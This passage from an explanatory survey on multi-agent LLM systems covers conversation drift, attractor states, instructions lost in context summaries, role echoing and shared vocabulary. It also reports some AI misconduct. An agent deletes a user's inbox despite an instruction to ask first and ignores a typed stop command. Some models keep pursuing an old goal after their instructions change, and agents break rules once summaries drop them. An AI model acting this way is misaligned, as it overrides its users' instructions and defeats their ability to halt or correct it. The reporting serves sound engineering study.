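| Internal activity linked to agreeableness, turned down | Collapse persisted |
| Training that rewards new meanings | An early jump, then gibberish |
| Number of agents: one, five or ten | More agents used more words, with no consistent gain in meaning |
| Two other software frameworks | Average distance stayed low, at 0.23 and 0.21 |
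| Unrelated text, inserted every 30 rounds | Brief displacement, no lasting change |

Conversations among three copies of a model narrowed as before even after the researchers cut its measured preference for agreeing with people by 58%. This result is informative because excessive politeness is an obvious possible cause of the narrowing. The cut was strong enough that the model, when asked whether it agreed that 2 + 2 = 4, began its answer with "No" before calling the statement a fact.

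Most conditions had only three runs per model, and Kong and colleagues corrected strictly for multiple comparisons, so the tests could have missed modest benefits. They also tried only one or a few versions of each idea.

In the run with one agent, a model continued from its own earlier output, and its distance from the opening also rose early and then slowed. This pattern therefore probably doesn't require conversation between agents, which fits an explanation based on how models reuse text. Language models have components called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current words and make whatever followed them more likely to follow again. The researchers replayed transcripts through Llama 3 8B and examined 759 cases of this kind. In 61% of them, the earlier continuation was the model's top prediction. The replay used only one small model, so this mechanism is still only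 a possible explanation.

These results don't show that anchors fail. Kong and colleagues left out a topic to see what the models would do without one. The inserted passages were noise unrelated to the agents' discussion. They never entered the agents' memories, and only GPT-4-mini received them. A fare table, by contrast, gives an agent information that is relevant to its next sentence and can show that an earlier one was wrong. The role prompts come closest to an anchor, but they instructed the agents to keep producing new research ideas and gave no task that the agents could finish or fail.

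A developer may even want a conversation to stay close to its opening. Two agents writing a bus guide should stay on the subject of buses, and the danger for them is repetition. But agents meant to generate research ideas have failed if they cover only a small range.

### Where conversations come to rest

Kong and colleagues trained a classifier on short runs to recognise which of the five models had written a passage, and it was right 97% of the time over the 1,000-round runs. The conversations therefore did not all collapse into the same text. Each model seems to settle into its own attractor, a state that conversations approach from many different starting points.

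*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes debates among seven models on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, where the conversation ended up depended more on the model than on the topic. Debates between different models usually ended somewhere between the two models' own end states, and the partners did not influence each other equally. Changing one agent's model could therefore change where a conversation ends up, even with the same instructions.

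*models have some pretty funny attractor states* (2026), a more informal set of experiments, describes some of the end states. Two copies of a model talked for 30 turns after an open-ended prompt such as "Let's have an open conversation. Explore freely." GPT-5.2 tended to design frameworks and then keep refining them. Other conversations turned into goodbyes that neither copy ended. The OLMo models had no single characteristic end state, although some of their training checkpoints got stuck repeating the same messages word for word.

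The same post includes a small test of whether instructions can keep a conversation out of its attractor. Two copies of GPT-5.2 given only climbing as a topic started sensibly, then kept redrafting a remark about how gyms grade their climbs, and ended by sending "Grades are local" back and forth. When the copies had no topic but were given nine prohibitions against the model's usual habits, such as designing protocols or numbering versions, the conversation began normally but had turned into a branching decision scheme by turn 22. With both the topic and the prohibitions, they were still discussing climbing at the end of all three runs. Three runs of one model are limited evidence, but they suggest that assigning a topic may not be enough if the model's habits lead elsewhere.

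More controlled evidence points the same way. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts along chains of models, with each model producing a new version of the text it received. They tracked the texts' toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. Open-ended instructions produced stronger attraction than more constrained tasks did. Attraction was also stronger for toxicity than for length, so a text could keep a steady length while its tone was still changing.

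The best-known attractor appears in conversations between copies of Claude. Anthropic reported in 2025 that copies left to talk freely tended to move on to consciousness and then to spiritual themes, gratitude and near-silence. In Asterisk's interview *Claude Finds God*, someone who had read the transcripts called the pattern startlingly consistent. Even in automated tests where the models had specific tasks or roles, about 13% of interactions reached the same state within 50 turns.

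In *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Scott Alexander attributes drift to a slight bias, almost invisible in one reply, that grows as a model keeps building on its own output. For example, if each reply is 10% warmer in tone than the one before, the warmth multiplies by about 17 (1.1^30) after 30 replies, though no single step would look odd to a reader. This growth has to stop eventually, because language can only get so warm, and the conversation then looks stable. On this account, an attractor is the end of a runaway process, so levelling off doesn't show that a conversation has stayed close to where it started.

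Pairing different models doesn't reliably break the loop. *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?* describes a conversation in which Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 began by discussing the nature of consciousness and went on to write about "cosmic comedy" in increasingly ornate language. This is only one transcript, but Kong and colleagues also failed to widen conversations by mixing models.

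### Does isolation make decline inevitable?

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that no society of agents can improve itself continuously, stay completely isolated from people and remain safe all at once. The paper counts factual accuracy as part of safety, so its argument also covers agents that come to agree on something false.

In their model, a probability distribution π* represents ideal outputs by human standards, and Θ(t) represents the agents' parameters at round t. In every round the agents generate a set of texts and then retrain on those texts alone. Isolation means that the next state depends on the current state and on chance, with no further influence from π*. From this they derive

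I(π*; Θ(t+1)) ≤ I(π*; Θ(t))

In the formula, I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The formula is an instance of the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Just as a photocopy of a photocopy can't recover detail that the first copy lost, agents that learn only from their own output can't gain information about human standards.

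As stated, though, the formula is trivial. Wang and colleagues define π* as a fixed distribution, so within the model there is no uncertainty about it for the agents' state to reduce. The mutual information between π* and anything else is therefore zero, and the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0.

The argument can be fixed by treating the right standard as unknown. Suppose the age limit for free bus travel is equally likely to be five or twelve, which is one bit of uncertainty, and the agents start with a note that is right 90% of the time. The note carries about 0.53 bits of information about the true limit. If the agents miscopy it 10% of the time in each round, it is right 82% of the time after one round and carries about 0.32 bits, and this falls towards zero over further rounds. If they copy it perfectly, it still carries 0.53 bits after a thousand rounds. Both cases satisfy the inequality,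 which rules out an increase in information but doesn't require a loss.

Without outside input, the agents can't improve on 0.53 bits, and they won't find out if the bus company changes the limit next month. They can still avoid getting worse if they copy carefully.

To show that agents do get worse, Wang and colleagues add an argument about rare behaviour. If a certain kind of safe answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the agents generate 1,000 texts to retrain on, there is about a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) that none of the texts contains it. An answer missing from the training texts gets no direct reinforcement. Wang and colleagues then assume that its probability shrinks by at least a set proportion, apart from a small error term. This is plausible, since models trained repeatedly on their own output are known to lose rare material, but it assumes the decline that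 the theory is supposed to prove. Even with this assumption, their formal result is that isolated systems "typically" move towards degradation, whereas they call safety in such systems impossible in the abstract.

The model also assumes retraining, but most agents that talk to each other are never retrained. Their parameters stay fixed while their context changes. A version of the argument still applies, because if a summary drops a source link and no other copy exists, the agents can't restore it by further discussion. But if the developer's software puts the original instructions in each agent's context at every step, they stay intact even when the conversation becomes garbled.

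### What happened in the experiments

Wang and colleagues also tested two self-improving systems built on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, for 20 rounds each. In one, an agent set questions, another answered them, and both updated their parameters. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in a memory. After each round, the researchers tried to provoke harmful answers with 50 dangerous requests and an automated attack, and checked truthfulness with 817 questions that often draw answers based on popular misconceptions.

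Both systems became easier to attack and less truthful. In the retrained system, the average harmfulness of answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a 1-to-5 scale. The system with a memory lost its resistance to attack more slowly, but its truthfulness fell more steeply. Wang and colleagues suggest that summaries of earlier discussions may have spread and reinforced factual errors, which would be a concern for any team of agents that relies on shared notes.

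The decline is real for these systems, but the experiment doesn't show that isolation caused it, because there was no comparison run in which the same agents also received outside corrections. The starting score of 3.6 also means the attack was already drawing fairly harmful answers before any self-improvement.

Their other evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for agents. Agents there elaborated an invented religion called Crustafarianism, and one agent responded to a call to overthrow humanity by posting the same compliment about "insightful architecture" several times. These examples show that such behavior happens, but the researchers selected them and give no rates. Moltbook also isn't a closed loop, because people set up the agents and can steer what they post.

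Wang and colleagues propose several remedies, which they did not test. Two of them would bring in information that the agents lack. In one, an external verifier, either a set of rules with a fixed knowledge base or a human reviewer, would check the agents' texts before the agents learn from them. In the other, the agents would receive real-world data from time to time. Wang and colleagues also suggest raising the temperature, but this adds no outside information, and it did not reliably widen the conversations that Kong and colleagues studied.

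Another proposal is to compare the agents with the original model at intervals and restore a saved version if they have drifted too far. This requires a copy that the agents cannot change, but no outside input. The copy could stop them from drifting, but it would also preserve any mistake they started with.

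## Keeping the task and each agent's role in view

The assignment is the most useful thing to keep where the agents can't alter it. It covers what they are to produce, the rules they must follow and each agent's role. To remind the agents of it, a developer has to decide who holds the text, whether to quote or summarise it, when to repeat it and how to change it.

### How to restate a goal

Suppose the charity's assignment is to write a one-page bus guide for new residents, take every fare from the bus company's table, and get the charity's approval before publishing anything. The procedure has four steps.

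1. Keep the assignment and the role descriptions in a file that the agents can read but not edit, and make one person responsible for it.
2. Have the software copy the text word for word into every agent's context. Summaries can report progress, but they shouldn't replace the assignment.
3. Repeat the text at fixed points: after every summary, after a set number of turns, and before any step that is hard to undo. A drift alarm can trigger an extra reminder.
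4. If the assignment changes, replace the text for all agents at once, announce the change in the conversation, and state what should happen to the work already done.

The evidence is strongest for quoting the assignment. *RECAP* (2026) describes software that does this during compaction, the replacement of an agent's history with a summary. When an agent's context gets too full, the agent writes a hand-off summary of its progress, constraints and remaining work. The software then starts a new context with the original task prompt, the summary, and the agent's latest action and its result. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that the agent later writes its next summary partly from this one, which is by then its only record of the earlier work. Anything a summary drops therefore stays lost, but the software preserves the task prompt by carrying it over unsummarised.

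Some agent software doesn't protect the task prompt. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) used a popular open-source program in which the summary replaces everything, including the message that sets the task. Their agents had to rebuild existing software tools under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and don't derive the new program from the old one. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. In real sessions between users and coding agents, summaries dropped instructions on how to work and what to leave alone roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

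In the bus guide example, the agents would probably keep following the instruction to write "one page for new residents", because they can see from the half-written guide what they are making. They may forget to wait for the charity's approval, because the draft contains no reminder of it.

Goldman (2026) reports that an agent used by Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, deleted an entire inbox despite an instruction to ask first. The arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. According to Yue, quoted on Willison's blog, the real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction".

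In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether agents still follow a rule after their context is summarized. Chen gave agents a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company, then other work, and finally a request that would break the rule. None of the seven models broke the rule while it was still in context. After one summary, they broke it in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never received a rule. To test whether the missing rule caused the breaches, Chen edited a summary. One model, GLM-5.1, broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary left it out and in none when Chen put it back. Copying the rule into the context after every summary took about 47 tokens and brought breaches back to zero for all seven models.

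Chen kept the summaries very short, so 30% is probably higher than a developer would see with longer ones. When the word limit rose from 15 to 300, the share of rules that survived rose from 23% to 88%. Summarising raised breaches by 50 percentage points when the rule came as an ordinary user instruction, but caused no extra breaches when the rule was in the system message, which many agent programs preserve.

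There is less evidence about when to give reminders. Reminders at two fixed turns modestly reduced drift in the experiment by Dongre and colleagues. Fixed reminders also don't need a drift detector, which is an advantage because the one described later in this section raised far more false alarms than correct ones.

Getting agents to adopt a new goal is harder than reminding them of the current one. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had agents run a simulated share portfolio for profit, then edited the system prompt after 15 steps to make cutting emissions the goal, without sending a message about the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. In another test, several models took over a portfolio after a planned change of goal. They invested new money according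 to the new goal but kept the shares bought under the old one, although the prompt told them to use the whole budget. An announcement of a new goal should therefore say which earlier decisions to reverse.

An outdated reminder can be worse than none. If the charity decides that the guide should be for tourists but only the layout agent is told, the software will keep sending the other agent its original instruction to write for new residents. Each reminder then makes the agents' work diverge further, even though both are following their instructions.

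### How often agents abandon their roles

An agent can slip out of its role even while the role's description stays in its context, which is the main finding of the echoing study by Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce. They paired 22 models and model settings in the customer's role with three in the seller's role, for 66 configurations. The agents bargained over hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies, and each had tools, private instructions and a private scoring system. The researchers ran more than 2,500 conversations and calculated echoing rates from the 93% that ended in a deal.

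Depending on the model and the setting, an agent took on its partner's role in 5% to 70% of these conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash had high rates in every setting, from 64% to 73%. GPT-4o's rate varied much more, from 58% for cars to 25% for hotels and 17% for supplies. GPT-5 stayed at or below 10%, but the small Llama 3.1 8B also did fairly well at 11.5%, so a model's general ability doesn't explain the differences.

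More reasoning effort did not reduce echoing. Models that reasoned before answering echoed in 32.7% of conversations at low effort, 32.8% at medium and 32.9% at high, compared with 37.7% for models that did not. In the reasoning the researchers could read, the models rarely checked whether a message suited their role.

Agents playing customers slipped out of their role more often than agents playing sellers. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect this is because models are mostly trained to serve people and seldom to act as the customer. They didn't test this explanation, but most models didn't echo the other agent at all in simulated medical consultations, where the roles are more clearly separated.

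Echoing usually began after seven or more turns, with a median of turn 8, and most conversations ended before turn 10. Some of these late slips look like closing formalities. In one conversation, the customer agent had already booked a room for $140 and received the hotel's confirmation. It then repeated the confirmation back to the hotel, adding "We look forward to welcoming you". This broke its role but came too late to affect the price.

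Other breaches changed the substance of the negotiation. A buyer of battery cells, running on OpenAI's o3, wrote a formal proposal to *sell* 100,000 of them at $3.20 each. A car buyer started offering terms as though it were the dealer, and quoted $35,000 for a car that the real dealer had just priced at $36,000 with the same extras. The dealer agreed, which saved the buyer $1,000, but such slips can't be relied on to help the buyer. A developer who counts role breaches should also record what each one changed.

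### Role prompts, response formats and labels

Shekkizhar and colleagues tried three levels of role prompt. For the hotel customer they were:

- *Minimal*: the agent learns only that it is a customer agent.
- *Behavioural*: the prompt adds that it needs a room and is comparing options to find the best value.
- *Identity boundary*: the prompt adds that it represents only the customer and is "not responsible for the hotel's business success, revenue, or occupancy goals".

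The stronger prompts helped some models a little, but Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed between 64% and 73% with all three. Other parts of the prompt may be part of the reason. Every version of the customer's instructions included the line "You have flexibility in pricing and room assignments", which sounds like something a hotel would tell its own staff. The strongest prompt also described the agent as booking a room for itself, while the instructions below it described booking one for a human. Before adding warnings to a role prompt, a developer should check that the whole prompt describes the same role.

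A change to the response format worked better. Instead of free text, each agent had to fill in two fields at every turn:

- `role`: "Short description of the agent's identity or role"
- `message`: "The complete response to input message"

Echoing fell to 9% when each agent stated its role before writing its message. The software passed only the message to the other agent. The format may help because the agent has just stated its role when it starts the message.

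The comparison was with free-text replies, in 24 configurations using GPT and Claude Sonnet models. It excluded Gemini because Gemini failed to combine tools with structured output. The 33% average includes the Gemini models, which had high rates, so the 9% result should not be compared directly with it.

Where the reminder goes also matters. The researchers tried adding the role description to the agent's own last message every few turns, but this failed. The agent treated the addition as part of its own style and began sending it to its partner, including the heading "Internal reassertion of my identity instruction". One agent playing a customer did this right after telling the hotel that the reservation was confirmed. A reminder should come from the software, in a part of the context that the agent won't mistake for its own writing.

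In a later test, Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, changed how the speakers are labeled in the conversation. Every message is one agent's own words and the other agent's input, so one set of speaker labels can't suit both. Their software stores who wrote each message and gives each agent a copy in which the speakers are SELF and PARTNER. They tested GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus in all nine pairings. Human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on the pair, when the agents used an ordinary transcript, and in none when they used the new labels.

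The paper is inconsistent about how annotators arrived at that zero. According to the text, they read every relabelled conversation, but according to a table caption, they checked only those that a model judge had flagged. If the caption is right, they could have missed some cases. The judge flagged 3% to 24% of the relabelled conversations, and the annotators considered all of these false alarms. Labels are also unlikely to be the full explanation, because echoing still occurred in the Salesforce study, where each agent already had its own version of the history, with its own messages stored under its own label.

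None of these tests used the leading models of 2026, but *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) tested three newer speech models in role-plays such as a doctor seeing a patient. When the partner kept going off topic, the models reacted in different ways, and one held its role more firmly than before. A developer therefore needs to test the actual pair of models, including with a difficult partner.

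### When a debate makes the answer worse

Agents working on the same side can lose their way too. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, studied debates in which three copies of Llama 3.1 70B, each playing a different expert, discussed a problem for seven turns. The agents voted on an answer after every turn, and the researchers scored it against a known solution. They call the change in score from one turn to the next FOCUS:

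FOCUS(r) = score(r) − score(r−1)

A debate has problem drift if the changes in score from one turn to the next add up to less than zero over a stretch of turns. If a translation scores 0.94, then 0.95, then 0.92, the changes are +0.01 and −0.03, so the debate has drifted by −0.02. It has recovered if a later answer brings the score back to where it was before the drift.

| Task | Debates that drifted | Of these, recovered |
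|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing a sentence | 88.6% | 19.8% |
| Translating a sentence | 76.3% | 8.5% |
| Summarising a news article | 74.6% | 19.0% |
| Following precise instructions | 20.8% | 44.7% |
| Filling a blank by reasoning | 14.9% | 39.4% |
| Algebra word problems | 8.4% | 39.1% |
| Questions that need planning | 6.6% | 18.5% |
| Three tests of knowledge and moral judgement | At most 15.5% | 23.3% to 45.4% |

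The high drift rates for the three writing tasks overstate the problem, because the score measures similarity to one reference text and any fall counts as drift, however small. In one translation debate, an agent proposed replacing "statement" with "claim" to sound more formal. The reference translation used "statement", so the change could lower the score without making the translation worse. Drift was rarer in the multiple-choice tests, but there it meant that agents abandoned a right answer for a wrong one.

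Despite its name, problem drift is a fall in answer quality, and it can happen while the agents stay on topic. Becker and colleagues also measured how far the messages moved in meaning from the task description, and found that this distance had almost no correlation with FOCUS.

The agents hadn't forgotten the task either, since every prompt repeated it along with the agent's role and the current solution. Each prompt also included the instruction "Improve the current solution", although the agent could reply that it agreed. In 99% of debates the agents first agreed within two turns, so for most of the debate they kept receiving an instruction to improve an answer they had already accepted.

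Eight human experts looked for causes in 170 drifting debates and could choose more than one for each. They found a lack of progress in 35%, poor feedback in 26%, a lack of clarity, including overanalysis, in 25%, and straying from the topic or the instructions in 21%. In 29 debates they found no clear error of the listed kinds. Repetition can't lower a score by itself, but agents with nothing new to add tended to suggest small changes, and some of those changes did damage. The experts didn't examine debates that went well, so the percentages don't measure how much each problem raises the risk of drift.

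The correct solution isn't available to score answers against while a conversation is running, so Becker and colleagues built DRIFTJudge, which compares each turn's answer with the previous one and reports drift if the newer answer seems worse. On one of the knowledge tests it was 91% accurate, but it found only 57% of the real drops in answer quality, and 15% of its alarms were correct. At those rates, in 1,000 turns with about 24 real drops, it would catch about 14 and raise about 78 false alarms.

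DRIFTJudge also runs on the same model as the agents, so it may share their mistakes. In one debate, the agents had correctly answered that 19% of Chinese pupils aged 13 to 15 had been in a fight at school. One agent then cited a survey that supposedly put the figure at 29%. Another, in its role as a data analyst at the World Health Organization, claimed to confirm this, and on the next turn the group voted for the wrong answer. A judge on the same model would see one estimate with no source and another with an official-sounding source, without a copy of the survey to check.

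The researchers tried two ways to correct a drifting debate. One was to redo the turn. The other, DRIFTPolicy, adds a fourth agent that advises the others after being told that the discussion "is going badly" and given the list of common errors. DRIFTPolicy reduced the number of drifting debates by 31% for weaker agents running on Qwen2-7B. For Llama 3.1 70B, it reduced the average number of drifting debates on the knowledge test from 49.0 to 39.7 out of 373, a 19% reduction that varied a lot between runs. Redoing the turn reduced the average slightly more, to 35.7.

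In these tests the researchers used the known solutions to decide when to step in. When they used DRIFTJudge instead, redoing turns cut Llama's average accuracy loss over the debate from 4.65 points to 2.59. For the Qwen agents, DRIFTPolicy cut the loss from 3.66 points to 0.08. Even with help, the agents were on average no more accurate after seven turns than at the start.

### When to stop, and what to carry over

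Stopping sooner would have been a better remedy for many of these debates. In all ten tasks, the answer got worse between the first and seventh turns more often than it got better. But it did improve in 4% to 38% of debates, depending on the task, so always stopping after one turn would lose these improvements. A reasonable rule is to continue while the agents are adding new evidence or fixing a fault that a test has found, and to stop once the result passes its checks or a full round adds nothing. A maximum number of turns can end debates that this rule fails to stop.

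Luo and Laban automated the decision of when to end simulated advice sessions. After a minimum number of turns, a model reads the latest messages and ends the conversation if it finds signs of closure, such as thanks or a goodbye. Each agent is limited to 25 turns. Checking for closure would cut short the repeated farewells that some pairs of models fall into, but it would be a poor test of whether the bus guide is finished, because agents can thank each other without having written it.

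The software that runs the agents should hold the power to stop them. When Yue's agent, a program called OpenClaw, started deleting emails, Yue typed "STOP OPENCLAW" into the conversation, but the agent kept going. Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

The developer can restart a stopped job with a fresh context. One reason to do so early is that accuracy falls as the context fills. *Slipstream* (2026) cites reported losses of 13.9% to 85%, even when all the relevant information is still present.

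The smallest restart repeats a single turn, which loses very little but helps only if the trouble began in that turn. A larger one starts from the assignment and a summary, and how much it loses depends on where the work is stored. Salle and colleagues varied how full the context could get before it was compacted into a summary, so that some runs had more than 15 summaries and others one or two. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, this made no measurable difference to the quality of the work, most of which was saved in files. But GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, scored 0.38 on reproducing research papers with the most frequent summaries and about 0.60 with fewer.

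Summarizing can lose more from a conversation whose results exist only in its messages. A summary keeps what seems important to the model that writes it, as *Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes, and that may not be what the agents need later. The reasons behind decisions are easy to lose. If the agents left the night bus out of the guide because the company is about to cancel it, and the summary mentions only the finished timetable, the next agents may put it back. Saving the complete history in a file doesn't reliably solve this. When Salle and colleagues told their agents where to find such a file, no model did better, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse.

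Carrying over too much of an earlier transcript can also pass on its drift. In the share-trading simulation, Menon and colleagues let newer models continue from a transcript in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted away from its goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had kept to the goal for 30 steps when they started fresh, but they followed the older model's drift after taking over. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. In a simpler simulation of a hospital emergency room, most models recovered, so the danger varies with the task.

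After a conversation has drifted, the new context should contain the original assignment, the files, the verified facts, and a short list of decisions with their reasons. The old argument can stay in the log. The files need checking too, because the new agents will inherit any mistake in them with no record of where it came from.

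## Making sure agents mean the same thing by the same words

Suppose a policy agent tells another agent to "flag high-risk cases", meaning every case that raises a concern, but the other agent flags only the severe ones. Many cases that should have been flagged go through, and neither agent has reason to suspect a problem because both are following the same instruction. Repeating the instruction word for word doesn't help, since the other agent already received it intact.

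Schoenegger and colleagues point out that even agents built on one model can come to differ, since one may have different instructions, extra training or a newer version of the model. These differences are hard to detect from the style of the conversation. In *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* (2025), Kandra, Demberg and Koller gave copies of GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B different ways of speaking and let them talk in pairs. Their sentence structures gradually became more alike. The study measured only syntax, so the agents could have come to sound alike while still meaning different things.

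### How to certify a word

Schoenegger and colleagues use the contradiction rate, described earlier as a measure of drift, to decide which words agents may rely on. Drawing on the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, they treat two agents as sharing a word's meaning if both apply it to the same cases.

1. Collect test events, such as past cases, and give each one a permanent identifier so that anyone can look it up.
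2. Ask each agent for a verdict on whether the word applies to each event: yes, no or neutral.
3. Record every verdict in a public ledger that nobody can alter afterwards. An outsider can then recheck the result.
4. Count the contradictions and calculate an upper bound on the true contradiction rate.
5. Add the word to the certified vocabulary if the bound is below a chosen threshold and both agents gave definite answers often enough. Agents may use only certified words for decisions that need agreement, but they can use any words for exploring ideas.
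6. Recertify at intervals with fresh events, and remove any word that fails.
7. Renegotiate a removed word. The agent with more definite verdicts on record supplies the meaning, the other adopts it, and both take the test again.

The renegotiation rule favours established usage over correct usage. If the flagging agent has judged more cases than the policy agent, its narrow meaning of "high-risk" would be adopted, even though the meaning was supposed to come from the policy. Schoenegger and colleagues call this step a sketch. A better rule would have the person responsible for the policy judge the test events too, then compare each agent's verdicts with that person's. This would also catch a wrong meaning that both agents share.

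### The arithmetic of a certificate

A test covers only a sample of cases, so a low contradiction rate may be luck. The Wilson upper bound estimates how high the true rate could plausibly be. For c contradictions in k comparisons, with p = c/k, it is

u = [ p + z²/(2k) + z × √( p(1 − p)/k + z²/(4k²) ) ] / (1 + z²/k)

As before, cases with a neutral answer don't count. The number z sets the confidence level, and for 95% it is 1.645.

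Take a threshold of 5%. With no contradictions, the formula shrinks to

u = z²/(k + z²) = 2.706/(k + 2.706)

This gives 5.04% for 51 comparisons and 4.95% for 52, so 52 comparisons without a contradiction are enough to certify a word. A single contradiction makes a large difference. For 1 in 60,

u = (0.0167 + 0.0225 + 0.0353)/1.0451 ≈ 0.071

The bound is 7.1%, so the word fails even though the agents contradicted each other on only 1.7% of the cases. A word with one contradiction needs at least 87 comparisons to pass.

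Short tests therefore reject many usable words. If two agents contradict each other on 2% of cases involving a word, the word has only a 35% chance of passing a test of 52 comparisons, which allows no contradictions. With 400 comparisons, the formula allows up to 12 contradictions, and the same word passes about 94% of the time.

### How far the guarantee holds

Schoenegger and colleagues state as a theorem that if a word passes, its true contradiction rate is at or below the threshold with at least the chosen confidence. But the Wilson bound is an approximation, and here it is slightly too lenient. If the true rate is just above 5%, the chance of 52 clean comparisons is about 0.95^52, or 6.9%, so the word would pass more often than the 5% the theorem allows. An exact test needs 59 clean comparisons, the smallest k for which 0.95^k is less than 0.05.

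Seven extra test cases add little work, but testing many words is a bigger problem. If a developer tests 100 words that all sit just above the threshold, about five will still pass an exact test. To keep the chance of even one false certificate below 5%, each word would have to pass at a level of 0.05/100, which takes 149 clean comparisons per word. Retesting has the same effect, since a borderline word that the agents renegotiate and retest ten times has about a 40% chance of passing at least once.

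The theorem also has the conditional probability backwards. The 95% is the chance that a bad word fails the test, not that a certified word is good. If all 100 words were bad, every certificate would be false. In practice, false certificates go mostly to words near the threshold, since a word with a true rate of 10% has only a 0.2% chance of 59 clean comparisons.

Even a correct certificate covers only one word. If a decision depends on ten certified words, each with a 5% contradiction rate, and the errors are independent, the agents will differ on at least one word in about 40% of cases. They could also agree on "high" and on "risk" but disagree on "high-risk", so a developer should test the phrases the agents use.

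The calculation also assumes that the test events resemble the real work and that the agents answer honestly. Schoenegger and colleagues thought the models they had in mind probably couldn't game the test. That assumption is weaker for newer models, so testing at random times, which they suggest for more capable agents, is worth doing now.

### What happened in the tests

In the simulations, two artificial agents used six colour words. The threshold was 5%, and random noise flipped about 1% of verdicts. Each condition had 100 runs.

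| How much the agents' meanings differed | Disagreement, all words | Disagreement, certified words | Words certified, of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| Moderately | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| Completely | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

Disagreement on certified words stayed near 2% throughout, as intended. When the agents' meanings were unrelated, 95 of the 100 runs certified no words. That is the right outcome, but it means the 1.8% disagreement rate must come from the other five runs. The method's drawback is visible in the top row, where two agents with identical meanings lost more than a third of their vocabulary to noise.

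In another simulation, one agent's meaning for a word changed partway through. Disagreement rose from 2.2% to 4.6% when the certified vocabulary was left unchanged. Recertifying the vocabulary identified the changed word and brought disagreement back to about 2%, but the vocabulary shrank from an average of 4.4 words to 3.5. Renegotiation raised the average to 4.0.

The only test with language models was small. Schoenegger and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-3B to moderate content by different standards, using six words. Restricting the agents to certified words reduced disagreement from 5.3% to 2.6%. But the test covered 50 events and two certified words, so there were at most 100 comparisons, and 2.6% amounts to one or two disagreements.

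Only "benign" and "sensitive" passed, while "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate" failed. A moderation team can't do its job without the four words that failed, so a developer would have to give both agents clearer definitions of them and test again. The test is still useful because it shows which definitions need work.

### Groups that settle on their own labels

Groups of agents can also arrive at shared labels without any help. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a model play the naming game. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five rounds, and its instructions didn't mention a group. With all four models tested, the whole group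 ended up using one letter, and groups of 200 did too.

The groups favoured some letters over others, although any letter would have worked equally well. When the only choices were Q and M, individual agents started out with no measurable preference, but the groups leaned towards M because of how the agents reacted to failure. A Llama 3.1 agent that had played M while its partner played Q, and then Q while its partner played M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing one agent alone would therefore not have predicted which letter the group would adopt.

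Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models may simply recognise the game from their training data. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that every model they asked assumed it was playing a single opponent. Models also recommended sticking with the first letter that worked, which would have prevented a group from agreeing, because different pairs start with different letters. For a developer, this dispute matters less than the fact that any letter was correct if the agents agreed on it, while a term like "high-risk" must also be applied to the right cases.

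A larger study measured how strongly agents follow a majority. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent one of two meaningless options, then repeatedly showed one agent everyone else's choices and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and no reward for agreeing. For nearly every model, the probability of choosing the first option followed the same curve:

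P(m) = ½ × [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the share of agents choosing the first option minus the share choosing the other, and β is the "majority force". If 30 of 50 agents favour the first option, m is 0.2. An agent then chooses that option 50% of the time if its β is 0, 60% if it is 1, and 82% if it is 3.75.

A group reaches full agreement quickly if β is more than about half the natural logarithm of the group's size. This threshold is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also falls as the group grows, which limits how many agents can agree. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Groups of 1,000 Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, the largest size tested, also reached agreement.

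*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes these limits to perception, since agents notice a large majority in a list of any length but miss a narrow one in a long list. If so, showing agents a tally instead of a list should help larger groups agree. But De Marzo and colleagues found no major difference in performance on simple counting tasks as lists got longer, so the cause is still in dispute.

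*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, August 2026) covered the published version of the study. De Marzo told Öz that the agents had shown a basic ingredient of coordination, not an ability to work together on complex tasks. The task also had no right answer, so the study doesn't show whether agents would resist a wrong majority. A strong pull towards the majority would spread a mistaken use of "high-risk" as readily as a correct one.

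### How a few agents can change a label

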